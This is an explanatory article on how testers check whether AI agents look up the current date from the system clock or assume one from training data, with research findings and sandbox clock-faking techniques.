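# Testing whether language models read the system clock or assume the date

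## Where a language model can get the date

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It computes a probability for every possible next word or fragment of a word, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. The computation uses a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers adjust the weights during training until the model predicts its training text well. People then use the model with the same weights for months or years.

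The probability of a language model's reply, p(reply | input, weights), depends only on the input and the weights. Running the same weights on the same input in 2026 and in 2031 therefore gives the same probabilities. The computer that runs the model has a clock, but the clock affects the reply only if software puts its reading in the input as text. Otherwise the model has only the dates in its training data to go on, and those are old by the time anyone uses the model.

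To test whether a model reads the system clock, testers give it a way to look up the date and a question or task that depends on the date, then check whether it looked up the date or assumed it.

### Memory, input text and tools

In October 2025, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, complained that the assistant kept assuming the year was 2024. The forum thread, *Can we make the agent aware of the current date?* (2025), describes the assistant putting "2024" into a search query when asked to search the web for best practices, although nobody had asked it for the date. The assistant is an *agent*, a language model that can act through tools such as a command line or a search engine. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes agents as working over many turns, calling tools and adapting to intermediate results, so a wrong year in an early step can spoil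 later ones.

A reply in the thread traced the error to the model's training data and offered two repairs. The user could write today's date into a rules file for the agent, or connect a tool that fetches the date. The error and its repairs cover the three routes by which a date reaches a model: memory of the training data, text in the input, and a tool call. (The rules file has a weakness of its own, since a date typed by hand is wrong the next morning.)

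A language model can get a date from memory without being given one. A model's *training cutoff* is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, the cutoff for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 is January 2026. The *default date* is the date a model gives or acts on when nothing in its input states one. For the Cursor agent, it was some time in 2024. The default date tends to be close to the cutoff. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions state a year within one year of the cutoff for their instruction training.

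A model that defaults to its training cutoff as the current date is usually wrong from the day it is released. Anthropic's specification page, *Claude Opus 4.5*, gives August 2025 as the end of that model's training data, 24 November 2025 as its release date, and 24 November 2026 as its earliest retirement date. If the model took its training cutoff for the present, it would have been nearly three months behind at release and would be nearly fifteen months behind by the earliest retirement date.

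A *context date* is a date stated in the text given to the model. The *harness* is the software that assembles this text. It writes the system prompt (the instructions that come before the user's first message), runs the model's tool calls and returns the results. Anthropic's *System prompts* reproduces the instructions that the harness in its chat apps gives to several Claude models. These instructions have a line near the top with a placeholder for the current date, which the app fills in at the start of every conversation. OpenAI recommends that developers who run its gpt-oss models also include the date. The sample system message in its guide to the "harmony" message format has a line giving the knowledge cutoff as 2024-06 and, below it, a line giving the current date as 2025-06-28.

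People use the word "harness" in different ways. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses it only for the software that makes an agent run, and calls the instructions, tools and format "scaffolding". The distinction matters little for a clock test, because a date can reach the model through either.

The date can also be added to the input without the tester's knowledge. Many developers send text to a model through an API (a programming interface) instead of a chat app, and expect to write the whole input themselves. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, the software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) reports asking GPT-5 for the current date through the API in August 2025, with no date in his request. The model correctly answered "2025-08-15", and he concluded that OpenAI was adding a prompt of its own. When he supplied a system prompt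 asking for French, the model gave the same date in French. Willison notes elsewhere that a line with the current date is common in almost every provider's prompts. A tester who sees a correct date and no tool call should therefore first suspect that the input contained the date.

The remaining source is the *system clock*, the date and time that the operating system reports. On most systems with a Unix-style command line, an agent can read it by running the command `date`. Testers who do not want an agent to run commands on a real machine give it a *sandbox*, an isolated computer or container, to run them in. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses sandboxes to limit a model's access to external systems and data. In its testing framework, Inspect, the `bash()` tool runs shell commands in a sandbox, as UK AISI's *Sandboxing* explains.

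A tool's output also reaches the model as text. In the harmony format, the harness appends the output to the conversation as a message before the model continues, so a clock reading ends up in the same input as a date in the system prompt. Unlike a date already in the context, a clock reading appears only if the model calls the tool, and clock tests measure whether it does.

### Answers that a model cannot recall

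The question "What is today's date?" has an *environment-dependent answer*, one that depends on the state of the machine or its surroundings when someone asks. A model therefore has to look it up rather than recall it. By contrast, the answer to "When did the Second World War end?" is 1945 on any computer in any year, so a model should answer from memory, without a search.

Two people who ask for the date at the same moment may need different answers if they are in different time zones. In *Hosted web_search tool injects a UTC "current date" into the model context*, one developer reported that attaching OpenAI's search tool to a request adds the date in UTC, the global reference time, and that this date overrides the local one the developer supplied. For a user five hours behind UTC, the model's date would then be a day ahead from 7 p.m. until midnight. Testers have to decide which time zone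 to use before they can mark an answer wrong.

Many other facts depend on the environment, such as the weather in Tokyo, which OpenAI's harmony guide uses to illustrate tool calls. But weather is a weak test of whether a model will look something up. The training data contains no particular temperature that a model would take for the current one, so calling the tool is the obvious choice. The date is a better test because the model can immediately produce a default date that is plausible and specific but wrong, so an agent that skips the lookup tends to make a visible error.

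The lookup also takes only one short command, `date`, with no password and no search results to sift. Lack of skill is therefore a poor explanation for failing to run it. When an agent fails a hard research task, by contrast, a tester may struggle to tell whether it never tried or tried and failed. The tester can also control the right answer with a *simulated clock*, a system clock set to a chosen date or advanced at a chosen rate. That date can be far from anything the model would assume.

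### One clock, four replies

Suppose that a model's training data ends in January 2026. A tester gives it a command line in a sandbox, sets the sandbox's clock to 14 March 2031, and asks for today's date. The tester's system prompt contains no date. Run in this sandbox, `date` would print something like `Fri Mar 14 10:30:00 UTC 2031`. A project folder holds a changelog, a running list of changes to a program, and its latest entry bears the *timestamp* 2 September 2029. (A timestamp is a written time attached to a message, file or log line.)

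If the model replies "14 March 2031", the date almost certainly came from the clock. The training data ends more than 1,800 days before that date, and a guess would have to pick the right day. The model may have run `date`, or it may have listed a directory and seen the same day in the timestamp of a file the sandbox had just created.

The reply "It is January 2026" suggests that the model is relying on memory. So does a somewhat later date such as "probably late 2026", which a model could reach without observing anything by allowing for the months between training and use. But a hidden date in the context can produce a very similar reply. If the tester runs the experiment in October 2026 on a platform that inserts the real date, the model may answer "October 2026" because its input contains that date. *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* (2026) describes a case in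 which a developer told the model gpt-5-mini to behave as though the date were 6 February 2026, but it reported 12 February, the date in the platform's own system message. One remedy is to repeat the question several times some weeks later, when a date based on memory should be roughly the same but an inserted date will have moved with the calendar.

A reply of "2 September 2029" clearly comes from the changelog. The model used what it found in its surroundings, but it mistook the date of a past entry for the current date. The entry shows only that the current date is no earlier than September 2029, assuming whoever wrote it had the date right. A tester can distinguish this error from assuming a date from memory only because the changelog's date appears nowhere else in the set-up and is years away from both the cutoff and the clock.

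The model might also *abstain*, meaning that it declines to give a date or says that the available information does not settle it. In a bare chat with no tools and no context date, abstention is the correct answer. In this sandbox it is a mistake, since one command would normally return the date. The model may have overlooked the command line as a source of dates, or it may have tried `date` and received an error because the harness was faulty. An abstention misleads nobody, which is a reason for a scoring rule to penalise it less than a confident wrong date.

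Only the harness's log of commands can show where the model got the date in any of these replies. The log matters most when it disagrees with the reply. For example, the log may show that the model ran `date` and received the 2031 reading, but still answered "January 2026". A test that looked only at the answer would conclude that the model never checked the clock, when it had the right date in its input and did not use it.

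### Cutoff, date and elapsed time

"January 2026" would have been the right answer if the question had been when the model's training data ends. Asking a model for that date is also unreliable, even though the date never changes for a given model. In the forum thread *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, someone writing on OpenAI's behalf confirmed that the company appends a sentence with the cutoff to gpt-4o mini's system message. According to the post, without that sentence the model lacks information about where its knowledge ends and is more likely to get the past year's events wrong.

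A cutoff stated in the prompt can be wrong too. In *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a developer posting as dmarkin reported that the model gave June 2024 as its cutoff, cited its system prompt, and would not confirm later facts. Another participant reproduced the behaviour and pointed to documentation that gives the cutoff as 31 August 2025. A tester should take the cutoff from the model developer's documentation, which may list more than one. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic lists May 2025 as the limit of reliable knowledge and August 2025 as the end of the training data. For the newer Claude Opus 5, both are May 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5*.

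A model needs both its training cutoff and today's date to work out how stale its knowledge is. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic's published system prompt for that model, instructs it to answer as a well-informed person of May 2026 would when talking to someone from the current date and time, which the app fills in. In the sandbox example, the gap between the two dates is a little over five years, but a model that knew only its exact cutoff could mistake it for five months.

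A third question is how much time has passed since a conversation or a job began. To answer it, a model needs two timestamps in its input or two readings of the clock. In OpenAI's harmony software, developers set the date in the system message through an option for the conversation's start date. If the harness never updates that date, the model's input will still contain it when a user returns three days later. Suppose the agent in the sandbox reads the clock at 10:30 on 14 March 2031 and starts a long calculation. It can state the clock's date, but it cannot work out how long the calculation took unless it reads the clock again or finds the finishing time in a log. The sandbox clock was years ahead of the real calendar from the start, but the difference between two readings is still correct as long as the clock runs at the normal rate.

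## Measuring the date a model assumes without a clock

Suppose a sandbox clock shows the real date, in October 2026, and an agent answers "2026" when a tester asks for the year. The agent may have read the clock, but a model that assumes a date in 2026 by default would give the same answer without one. To tell which happened, the tester needs a *baseline*, a record of the dates the model gives when its input contains no date and it cannot look one up.

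A baseline also helps a reader to judge published results that report only answers and no command logs. Let b be the share of baseline replies that match the date on the sandbox clock, c the share of correct answers in the clock test, and q the share of test runs in which the model looked up the date. If every lookup produces a correct answer, and the model otherwise answers as it did in the baseline, then

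c = q + (1 − q)b, and so q = (c − b) / (1 − b).

If a model answers correctly in 60% of test runs and gives the same date in 20% of baseline replies, then by this formula it looked up the date in about half of the test runs. When b is zero, c and q are equal, so it helps to set the clock to a date that the model would not give on its own. Both assumptions can fail (for example, a model may read the clock and misreport it), so a command log is better evidence where one exists.

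A baseline also helps explain wrong answers. If an agent replies "January 2025" and that is also its most common reply in the baseline, it probably relied on memory. If it never gave that date in the baseline, the tester should search the sandbox files and the prompt for the date.

### Running the baseline

The tester starts with the *rendered prompt*, the complete text the model receives after the harness fills in its templates. Templates and harnesses often add a date line that isn't in the question itself. The tester searches the rendered prompt for years, month names and timestamps, and deletes them. Some are easy to miss, such as the sample date in a tool's description or a model name like "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". The tester also deletes any sentence that gives the training cutoff, since a model can work out a plausible current date from it.

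Next, the tester removes all tools and the instructions that mention them. If the prompt still describes a command line, the model may make up a command and its result instead of answering.

The question needs several wordings, because a model may state a year in reply to one and decline to answer another. Van Adrichem and colleagues used ten. Some were direct, such as "As of today, what is the year?", while others asked for a story or a summary that begins with the current year. They worked hard to find wordings that their models would answer with a year, so their results give no abstention rate. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) tested models on news events, using a prompt that told them not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if they didn't know. For events after the end of each model's knowledge, the refusal rate with this prompt ranged from 13% for Google's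 small Gemma 3 4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A baseline for the date should include both wordings that press for a year and wordings that invite abstention, with a separate abstention rate for each.

Indirect questions are riskier. An informal LessWrong forum post, *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December*, describes putting that question to several models and asking for a one-word answer. They said yes, but they also said yes when asked whether any mammoths were still alive in December. The models apparently did not take "December" to mean the most recent one, as people do. The question therefore does not measure their default date, and a yes is not evidence that the date was before 2017.

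The tester should then repeat each wording many times in fresh conversations, using the same model version and settings as in the clock test. Deployed models usually pick at random among the probable next words, so a single reply may be unusual. Van Adrichem and colleagues instead used *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most probable next word and so returns one fixed answer per prompt. Ten wordings with twenty replies each give 200 replies. If a date appears in none of them, its true rate is below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence (three divided by the number of samples is the usual approximation).

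The record should keep each answer at its original precision and mark hedged ones, such as "probably 2025, but I can't check". An average year is a poor summary because it may not match any of the answers. If half the answers are 2015 and half are 2025, the average is 2020.

### The year that verb tense implies

A model can also reveal a date without stating one. English speakers write "In 1960 there were" and "In 2060 there will", and the switch between the two forms depends on when they are writing. van Adrichem and colleagues used this to estimate the current year implied by a model's predictions. They gave models the input "In {year} there", with each year in turn, and compared the probabilities of possible next words. They added up the probabilities of "was" and "were" for the past, and of "is", "are" and "will" for the present and future. The *tense-implied year* is the first year y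 for which

p(past | y) < p(present or future | y).

Their name for it is the "associative current year". The five verb forms together received over 90% of the probability on average in every model tested with this prompt, so the comparison leaves out little.

They applied it to 13 *base models*, which have been pre-trained to predict a very large body of text but not trained to follow instructions. The tense-implied year differed from the year of the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average. It was exact for four models, one or two years early for eight, and a year late for one. A version that added a month to the prompt had an average error of 0.75 years, though its estimate for OLMo2-7B was January 2029, five years after the cutoff.

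The result does not depend on one phrase. Six other templates gave a similar switch from past to present, as did twelve sentences that put the verb before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in {year}".

The tense-implied year seems to come from the training text. The training data for OLMo2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is public, so van Adrichem and colleagues could count how often each year appeared with each tense. Based on exact matches of their prompt, the data for the first of two pre-training stages implied 2020 and the data for the second implied 2024. The years implied by the two OLMo2 models also shifted later, from 2021 and 2022 after the first stage to 2023 and 2024 after the second.

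### The year that a model states

When van Adrichem and colleagues asked the same OLMo2 models directly for the year, the base models gave scattered answers. The table below shows the average year over the ten wordings, the spread between wordings (a standard deviation, in years) and the average probability that the model gave to its chosen year. *Instruction tuning* is further training on example requests and replies. Here it means only the first step of that training, supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

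| Stage of training | OLMo2-1B: stated year | Probability | OLMo2-7B: stated year | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, first stage | 2015 ± 2.3 | 4.3% | 2016 ± 3.7 | 5.0% |
| Pre-training, second stage | 2011 ± 15.0 | 6.1% | 2016 ± 3.8 | 5.7% |
| After instruction tuning | 2023 ± 0.0 | 60.0% | 2023 ± 0.0 | 52.5% |

Both models have a training cutoff of December 2023. Before instruction tuning, the years they stated were far too early, although their verb tenses already pointed to about the right year. After instruction tuning, all ten prompt wordings produced 2023.

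Instruction tuning could have this effect by teaching the model to answer the question properly or by supplying the year, since 2023 is also the most frequent year in the tuning data. To separate these, van Adrichem and colleagues retrained OLMo2-1B on altered data. In one version, they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data. The resulting model gave 2021 for all nine wordings that still produced a year, but with a probability of only 19%. A control model, tuned on the unaltered data, gave 2023 at 47.5%. So learning to follow instructions was enough to make the answers agree across wordings, but the last two years of the shift came from the years in the data.

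Eight other versions of the tuning data kept all the examples but added a constant to every four-digit number, so that the texts seemed to come from another time. The target years ranged from 1988 to 2223. Seven of the eight models stated the target year exactly, and the eighth was off by one year. A model whose tuning examples were all shifted forward by 200 years answered 2223.

The tense-implied year mostly did not move to the target year. It matched the target in one of the eight models, the one shifted to 2029, and was within three years of it in two others. It was 2020 in the model with a target of 1988 and 2022 in the model with a target of 2223.

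### Putting a year in the prompt

Developers usually correct a model's default date by writing the real one into the system prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested how well this works by inserting "The current year is" followed by each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. They used a version of OLMo2-1B whose instruction tuning had included a line of the same form, always with the year 2023.

This model's stated year matched the target for 94.6% of the 351 years, but its tense-implied year matched for only 1.7%. The control model, tuned without such a line, scored 50.7% and 1.4%. Both models' tense-implied years stayed between 2019 and 2030 across all the targets. A model told that the year was 1900 could repeat "1900" and still complete sentences as though 2015 were in the past.

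They then repeated the prompting test on newer and larger models, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5:

| Model | Stated year matches the prompt | Tense-implied year matches the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
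| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

A model's size does not reliably predict whether it will repeat the year given in its prompt. Gemma 3 12B (12 billion weights) nearly always did, while Gemma 3 27B (27 billion weights) did so for fewer than a third of the targets. A tester therefore cannot assume that a model will repeat a date it has just received.

The low figures in the middle column may understate how often the models gave the target year. The stated year is an average over ten wordings, rounded to a whole year, and it counts as a match only if it equals the target. If the target is 2100 and a model answers 2100 nine times and 2024 once, the average is 2092, which counts as a miss. The control version of OLMo2-1B missed about half of its targets but was off by only 6.82 years on average, which would fit a few stray answers among mostly correct ones. A tester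 running a similar check should instead report the share of matching replies for each wording.

Van Adrichem and colleagues also looked inside the models for the tense-implied year and the stated year. In OLMo2-7B, they found a single direction in the model's internal values, at the position of the year in the prompt, that controlled the tense. Copying the value along this direction from a prompt with one year into a prompt with another changed the predicted verb to match the first year. To find what controlled the stated year, they switched off parts of the network in turn, and the parts that mattered changed with the wording of the question. Editing the weights of OLMo2-1B also changed the two years separately. An edit aimed at verb tense moved the tense-implied year to within six years of all eight targets but left the stated year at 2022 or 2023. An edit aimed at the stated year hit every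 target without a matching change in tense.

### From word probabilities to agents

The tense experiments help explain why an agent might report the date in its prompt correctly and then write an old year into a search query. Repeating a date and acting on it may draw on different parts of what the model learned. The experiments are evidence that this can happen, because the year a model states can differ from the year its verb tenses imply. A correct answer to "What year is it?" is therefore weak evidence about what the model will do later in a task.

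But none of these models had a clock, a tool or a task. Choosing "were" over "are" after "In 2024 there" is a prediction about one word, and these experiments don't show that a model with an early tense-implied year goes on to pick wrong years in its work. The models are also small by 2026 standards, with at most 27 billion weights, and the retraining and editing experiments used a model with one billion. Large deployed models may behave differently. The largest Qwen model has the highest rate in the right-hand column of the table, though the Gemma models show no such pattern.

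Measuring the tense-implied year is also difficult in practice because it requires the probabilities of particular next words, which many companies that offer models through an API do not release in full. For most deployed agents, a tester can measure only what the model writes, which is what the baseline records. The probes are more useful for explaining a baseline result in an open model than for replacing the baseline in a closed one.

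### Why default dates fall near the cutoff or before it

A model trained on text up to January 2026 has much less training data about January 2026 than about January 2016, because people keep writing about a month for years after it ends, in reviews, histories, court cases and later news.

The way developers collect text can make the imbalance worse. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) tested models released between 2021 and early 2024 on monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023. It measured each model's *perplexity*, which is how badly the model predicts a text, and called the month with the lowest perplexity the model's "effective cutoff". For the open model RedPajama, this fell in mid-2019, although the training data included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023.

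The researchers searched the training data and found two causes. First, RedPajama, like most of the models in the study, relied heavily on Common Crawl, a public archive that periodically publishes large collections of web pages. A collection from 2023 contains many pages with old text, including copies of Wikipedia articles as they stood in 2016. Second, the filters developers use to remove duplicates missed copies that differed only in small details, and even some exact copies. As a result, old versions of an article appeared many times, while the 2023 version typically appeared once. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023.

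Models trained on another dataset, the Pile, were an exception that supports the explanation. The Pile's creators deliberately included their March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and March 2020 was the best-fitting month for these models. When Cheng and colleagues tested a model trained on a version of the Pile without the repeats, its effective cutoff was earlier.

*Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) found a similar lag in answers to questions. On a set of 20,000 questions whose answers change from year to year, LLaMA 2, with a cutoff in 2022, mostly answered from earlier knowledge, around 2019. Developers may well prepare their data differently now, but a model's reliable knowledge can still stop months before its training data does. According to Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on data through July 2025, but its knowledge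 is most extensive and reliable through January 2025. Of three later models in Anthropic's *Models overview*, two have a five-month gap and one has none.

A model's default date can be later than the age of its knowledge suggests. When van Adrichem and colleagues applied the perplexity method to OLMo2-1B, they got October 2018, more than five years before its cutoff. Its tense-implied year was 2023, and so was its stated year after instruction tuning. Tense likely depends more on when the training text ends than on how much recent text it includes. Even a small amount of text about 2022 will contain "In 2022 there were", while almost nothing in the data describes a year after the cutoff in the past tense. The stated year depends on the instruction-tuning data, which is smaller and often newer than the rest.

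Models' answers about changing facts lag further behind the cutoff. Van Adrichem and colleagues also asked the OLMo2 models about 18 things that change regularly, such as the latest host of the Summer Olympics. The base models gave the answer current at the cutoff in only 4% of cases and an outdated one in 81%. The instruction-tuned models declined to answer 54% of the questions and gave the current answer to 25%. A tester who inferred the default date from the president or champion a model names would usually get a year that is too early.

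A model's documented training cutoff roughly indicates its default date. If the model doesn't allow for the time since its training, that date is more likely to fall before the cutoff than after it. Measuring the baseline is still necessary because the gap between the two dates depends on tuning data that developers seldom publish.

### The cutoff that a model states

Asking the model for its training cutoff and using that as its default date may be simpler. Pęzik and colleagues compared three dates for each of 35 models, most of them released in 2024 and 2025: the cutoff the developer gave, the cutoff the model gave, and a cutoff they measured.

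The researchers collected 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week, and chose events that nobody could have predicted. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 2 against a reference answer, and its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators on a sample of 500 questions. The researchers then used an algorithm to detect dates at which a model's average score changed sharply. They tracked refusals separately, because a model trained to decline questions about recent events would score badly on them whether or not its training data contained the answers.

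For 23 of the models the developer had published a cutoff. Seventeen of the 23 stated an earlier date than the developer did, six stated the same month, and none stated a later one. Some of their results:

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Cutoff the model states | Measured change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | September 2022 | September 2023; March 2024 |
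| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024; January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023; December 2024 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | April 2025 | February 2023; January 2025 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023; September 2023 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |

Grok-4 scored about 1.7 out of 2 on events up to late 2024, a year after the cutoff it stated, so the stated cutoff was too early. Claude Sonnet 4's knowledge of recent events declined in two steps. Its average score was 1.25 for events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards.

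The largest gap is for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose stated cutoff of September 2021 is almost three years too early. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its training made it very cautious about claiming knowledge, or that its description of itself does not match its data. OpenAI published the same cutoff for the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, so gpt-oss-120b may be repeating statements about earlier OpenAI models from its training text, which would contain far more about those models than about one that did not yet exist. That would explain why the errors run in one direction, but the comparison does not test it. The comparison also lists only one stated cutoff for nearly every model, so it does not show how much the answer varies between samples.

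Pęzik and colleagues asked models when their training data ended, so none of these figures is a default date. A model could answer that question badly and still give a sensible estimate of today's date, or the reverse. The user who started the Cursor forum thread *Significant Time Awareness Issues with Claude Models in Cursor* found entries dated 2023 and 2024 in a changelog and questioned Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which called them "future dates" and said that the year was 2023. The user then asked several Claude models for today's date and, as a separate question, for their knowledge cutoff. In a baseline, each question should have its own conversation, because otherwise the first reply becomes part of the input for the second question.

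## Setting a sandbox clock that the model cannot guess

Once a tester has a baseline, they can set the sandbox clock to a date that is not among the model's baseline answers. This date should also differ from the real date, which a platform may insert into the prompt, and from any date in the prompt or project files. Each source of a date then leads to a different answer.

Suppose a model's default date is January 2026, the test runs on 7 October 2026, and the platform adds the real date to the system prompt without the tester knowing.

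| Where the model got the date | Answer if the clock shows the real date | Answer if the clock shows 14 March 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | January 2026 | January 2026 |
| System prompt | 7 October 2026 | 7 October 2026 |
| System clock | 7 October 2026 | 14 March 2031 |

If the clock shows the real date, a model gives the same answer whether it takes the date from the prompt or from the clock. A command log shows whether the model ran `date`, but not which of the two identical dates the model used.

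### Near, distant and past dates

Setting the clock a few weeks ahead of the real date causes few technical problems, but a model could guess roughly the same date without reading the clock, by estimating how long ago its training ended.

A model is much less likely to guess a date several years ahead. However, many network services stop working with the clock set that far forward, and the model may read the clock correctly but treat the date as wrong. There is little reason to set the clock past 19 January 2038, when some older software can no longer store the time.

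Dates before the training cutoff make results hard to interpret, because the model has learned about later events and so has good reason to reject the clock. Dates between the cutoff and the present avoid this problem, and they are the only dates for which a tester can supply real news that the model has not seen. That range may be short. As of October 2026, it is about five months for Claude Opus 5, whose training data ends in May 2026.

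A date several years ahead is usually the best choice when the tester asks a simple question about the date in a sandbox with no network. The tester can also draw a new date at random for each run, for example from the 1,826 days in the years 2029 to 2033. A model with no information about the clock then has at most a 1 in 1,826 chance of naming the date, however it guesses. Over 20 runs, each with its own draw, the chance of even one correct guess is about 1.1%.

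Two smaller choices prevent arguments about scoring. The first is a day of the month later than the 12th, because an answer like "03/04/2031" could mean either 3 April or 4 March. The second is a time in the late morning UTC, when the calendar date is the same almost everywhere in the world.

### Faking the time for some programs

The simplest way to control the date is to give the agent a tool, named something like `get_time`, that always returns the chosen date. This works for a model with no command line. If the agent has a shell, `date` still prints the real date and new files still have real timestamps. A tool with that name is also a strong hint to check the date, so the test no longer measures whether the model would check it unprompted.

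Programmers who test date-dependent code often freeze the time inside one program. The Python library freezegun, for example, replaces Python's date functions while a test runs. An agent's Python code gets the frozen date if it runs in that program, but any shell command it starts is a separate program and reads the real clock.

libfaketime (2022) covers many programs at once. Most Linux programs do not contain their own code for reading the clock. They are *dynamically linked*, meaning that they load this code from a shared library when they start. An environment variable called `LD_PRELOAD` makes the system load libfaketime ahead of the usual library. When the program then asks for the time, libfaketime's function runs instead and returns the false date. The machine's real clock does not change.

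According to its README, libfaketime cannot affect statically linked programs, which carry their own copy of the library code. It also cannot affect *setuid* programs such as `ping`, which run with their owner's privileges, or programs that load system libraries themselves, as many Go programs do. Java programs work, but they usually need an extra setting to avoid hanging.

Copies of libfaketime with the same version number can intercept different requests. libfaketime's *Releases* lists a feature added in version 0.9.10 that intercepts some requests a program makes through the general function `syscall()`. Debian's *faketime 0.9.12 0.2 changelog* records that the Linux distribution dropped this feature in February 2022 because it was unstable on some types of processor. A tester should therefore try every program the agent is likely to use instead of trusting the version number.

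The format of the false date matters too:

- `2031-03-14 10:30:00` stops the clock. A program that asks again five minutes later gets the same time.
- `@2031-03-14 10:30:00` starts a running clock, but by default each new process starts again from 10:30. Every `date` command is a new process, so an agent would see 10:30 each time. Setting `FAKETIME_DONT_RESET=1` lets time advance across the processes that one program starts.
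- `+1619d` adds 1,619 days to the real time, which gives 14 March 2031 if the test runs on 7 October 2026. This suits a harness that launches each command separately, because every process calculates from the same real clock. The tester has to recalculate the number each day.

Offsets in years are unreliable because libfaketime counts every year as 365 days. On 7 October 2026, `+5y` gives 6 October 2031, since 2028 is a leap year. A scorer who expected 7 October would mark a correct reading wrong. Changing the clock's speed is also unreliable. The setting `x10` makes time run ten times faster inside one program, but each new `date` command starts without the extra time gained so far.

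An agent can also discover libfaketime. The settings appear in the output of `env`, which lists environment variables, and the command `LD_PRELOAD="" date` prints the real date. A tester can instead put the settings in two system files, `/etc/ld.so.preload` and `/etc/faketimerc`, so that they apply to all commands. The agent may still be able to read these files. The README credits this method to David Burley of SourceForge, who needed sandboxes with different dates on a host with one shared clock.

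### Why a container shares its host's clock

Docker and similar software run programs in containers, which have their own files and processes but use the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel keeps the date, so a container normally has the same date as its host.

Linux separates containers with *namespaces*, which give a group of programs its own version of a system resource, such as the list of running processes. Docker blocks the system call that sets the clock because, according to its documentation, "Time/date is not namespaced". The call also requires a permission called `CAP_SYS_TIME`, which Docker withholds by default.

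A failed attempt to set the clock is easy to miss. In an example from KodeKloud's *Certified Kubernetes Security Specialist (CKS)*, a user with administrator rights inside a container tries to set the date to 19 April 2012. The command prints "Operation not permitted" and then the date 19 April 2012, so a set-up script that checked only the last line would wrongly report success. The tester should run `date` again as a separate command to see the actual date.

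Granting a container `SYS_TIME` is worse than leaving it out, because the container can then modify the host's system time, as Red Hat's *Chapter 8. Linux Capabilities and Seccomp* explains. That is useful for a program that keeps the host's clock accurate. In a clock test, setting the sandbox's date this way would change the date for every other container on the machine, including any test already under way.

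In an older post, jessfraz, in *Two Objects not Namespaced by the Linux Kernel*, listed time as one of the things that containers could not separate. Linux has since added time namespaces, but they do not change the date. According to the manual page *time_namespaces(7)*, they cover two clocks:

- `CLOCK_MONOTONIC`, which counts forward from an arbitrary starting point and which nobody can set.
- `CLOCK_BOOTTIME`, which does the same but includes any time the machine spent suspended.

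Time namespaces leave out `CLOCK_REALTIME`, the clock behind `date`, because including it would have made the kernel more complex and slower. In the manual page's example, moving the boot-time clock forward by seven days raises the reported time since start-up from 21 hours to one week and 21 hours, while the real-time clock advances by only the 55 seconds between the two readings. The developers wanted the clocks they did include to stay consistent when a container moves to another machine, which doesn't require changing the date. A tester could still use a time namespace to make a sandbox seem to have been running for a week.

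A virtual machine has its own kernel and therefore its own date. Setting its clock affects every program inside, including the static, setuid and Go programs that libfaketime misses. However, a virtual machine uses more memory and starts more slowly. The tester has to turn off any service that synchronises the clock with the internet or the host, and set the date again after a restart, because restarting may restore the real date.

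### Traces of another date

Setting the clock does not change dates already stored on the machine or sent by other computers. An agent may find these dates before it runs `date`.

| Trace | What its date shows | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| File modification times | When someone last wrote the file | `ls -lt --time-style=full-iso` |
| Version-control history | When someone wrote and committed each change | `git log --all --format='%aI %cI'` |
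| Package indexes (Debian, Ubuntu) | When the distribution published its list of available software | `grep '^Date:' /var/lib/apt/lists/*Release` |
| Web response headers | The web server's current date | `curl -sI https://example.com`, then read the line that begins "date" |
| Certificates | When the certificate becomes valid and when it expires | `openssl x509 -noout -dates -in FILE` |
| Log files | Start-up times, installations and errors | `journalctl -n 50` and `tail /var/log/dpkg.log` |
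| Kernel | When someone built the kernel | `uname -v` |

Older dates are not necessarily a problem. A real machine in 2031 would have plenty of files from 2026. The tester should look for dates later than the clock, which contradict it, and for the real date on anything recent. If the newest log entry before the test is from 7 October 2026, an agent could reasonably take that for today. (Installed package versions also hint at a machine's age.)

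Web headers are the hardest trace to remove, because the date comes from someone else's server. The tester has to block the network or pass all traffic through a proxy that rewrites the header.

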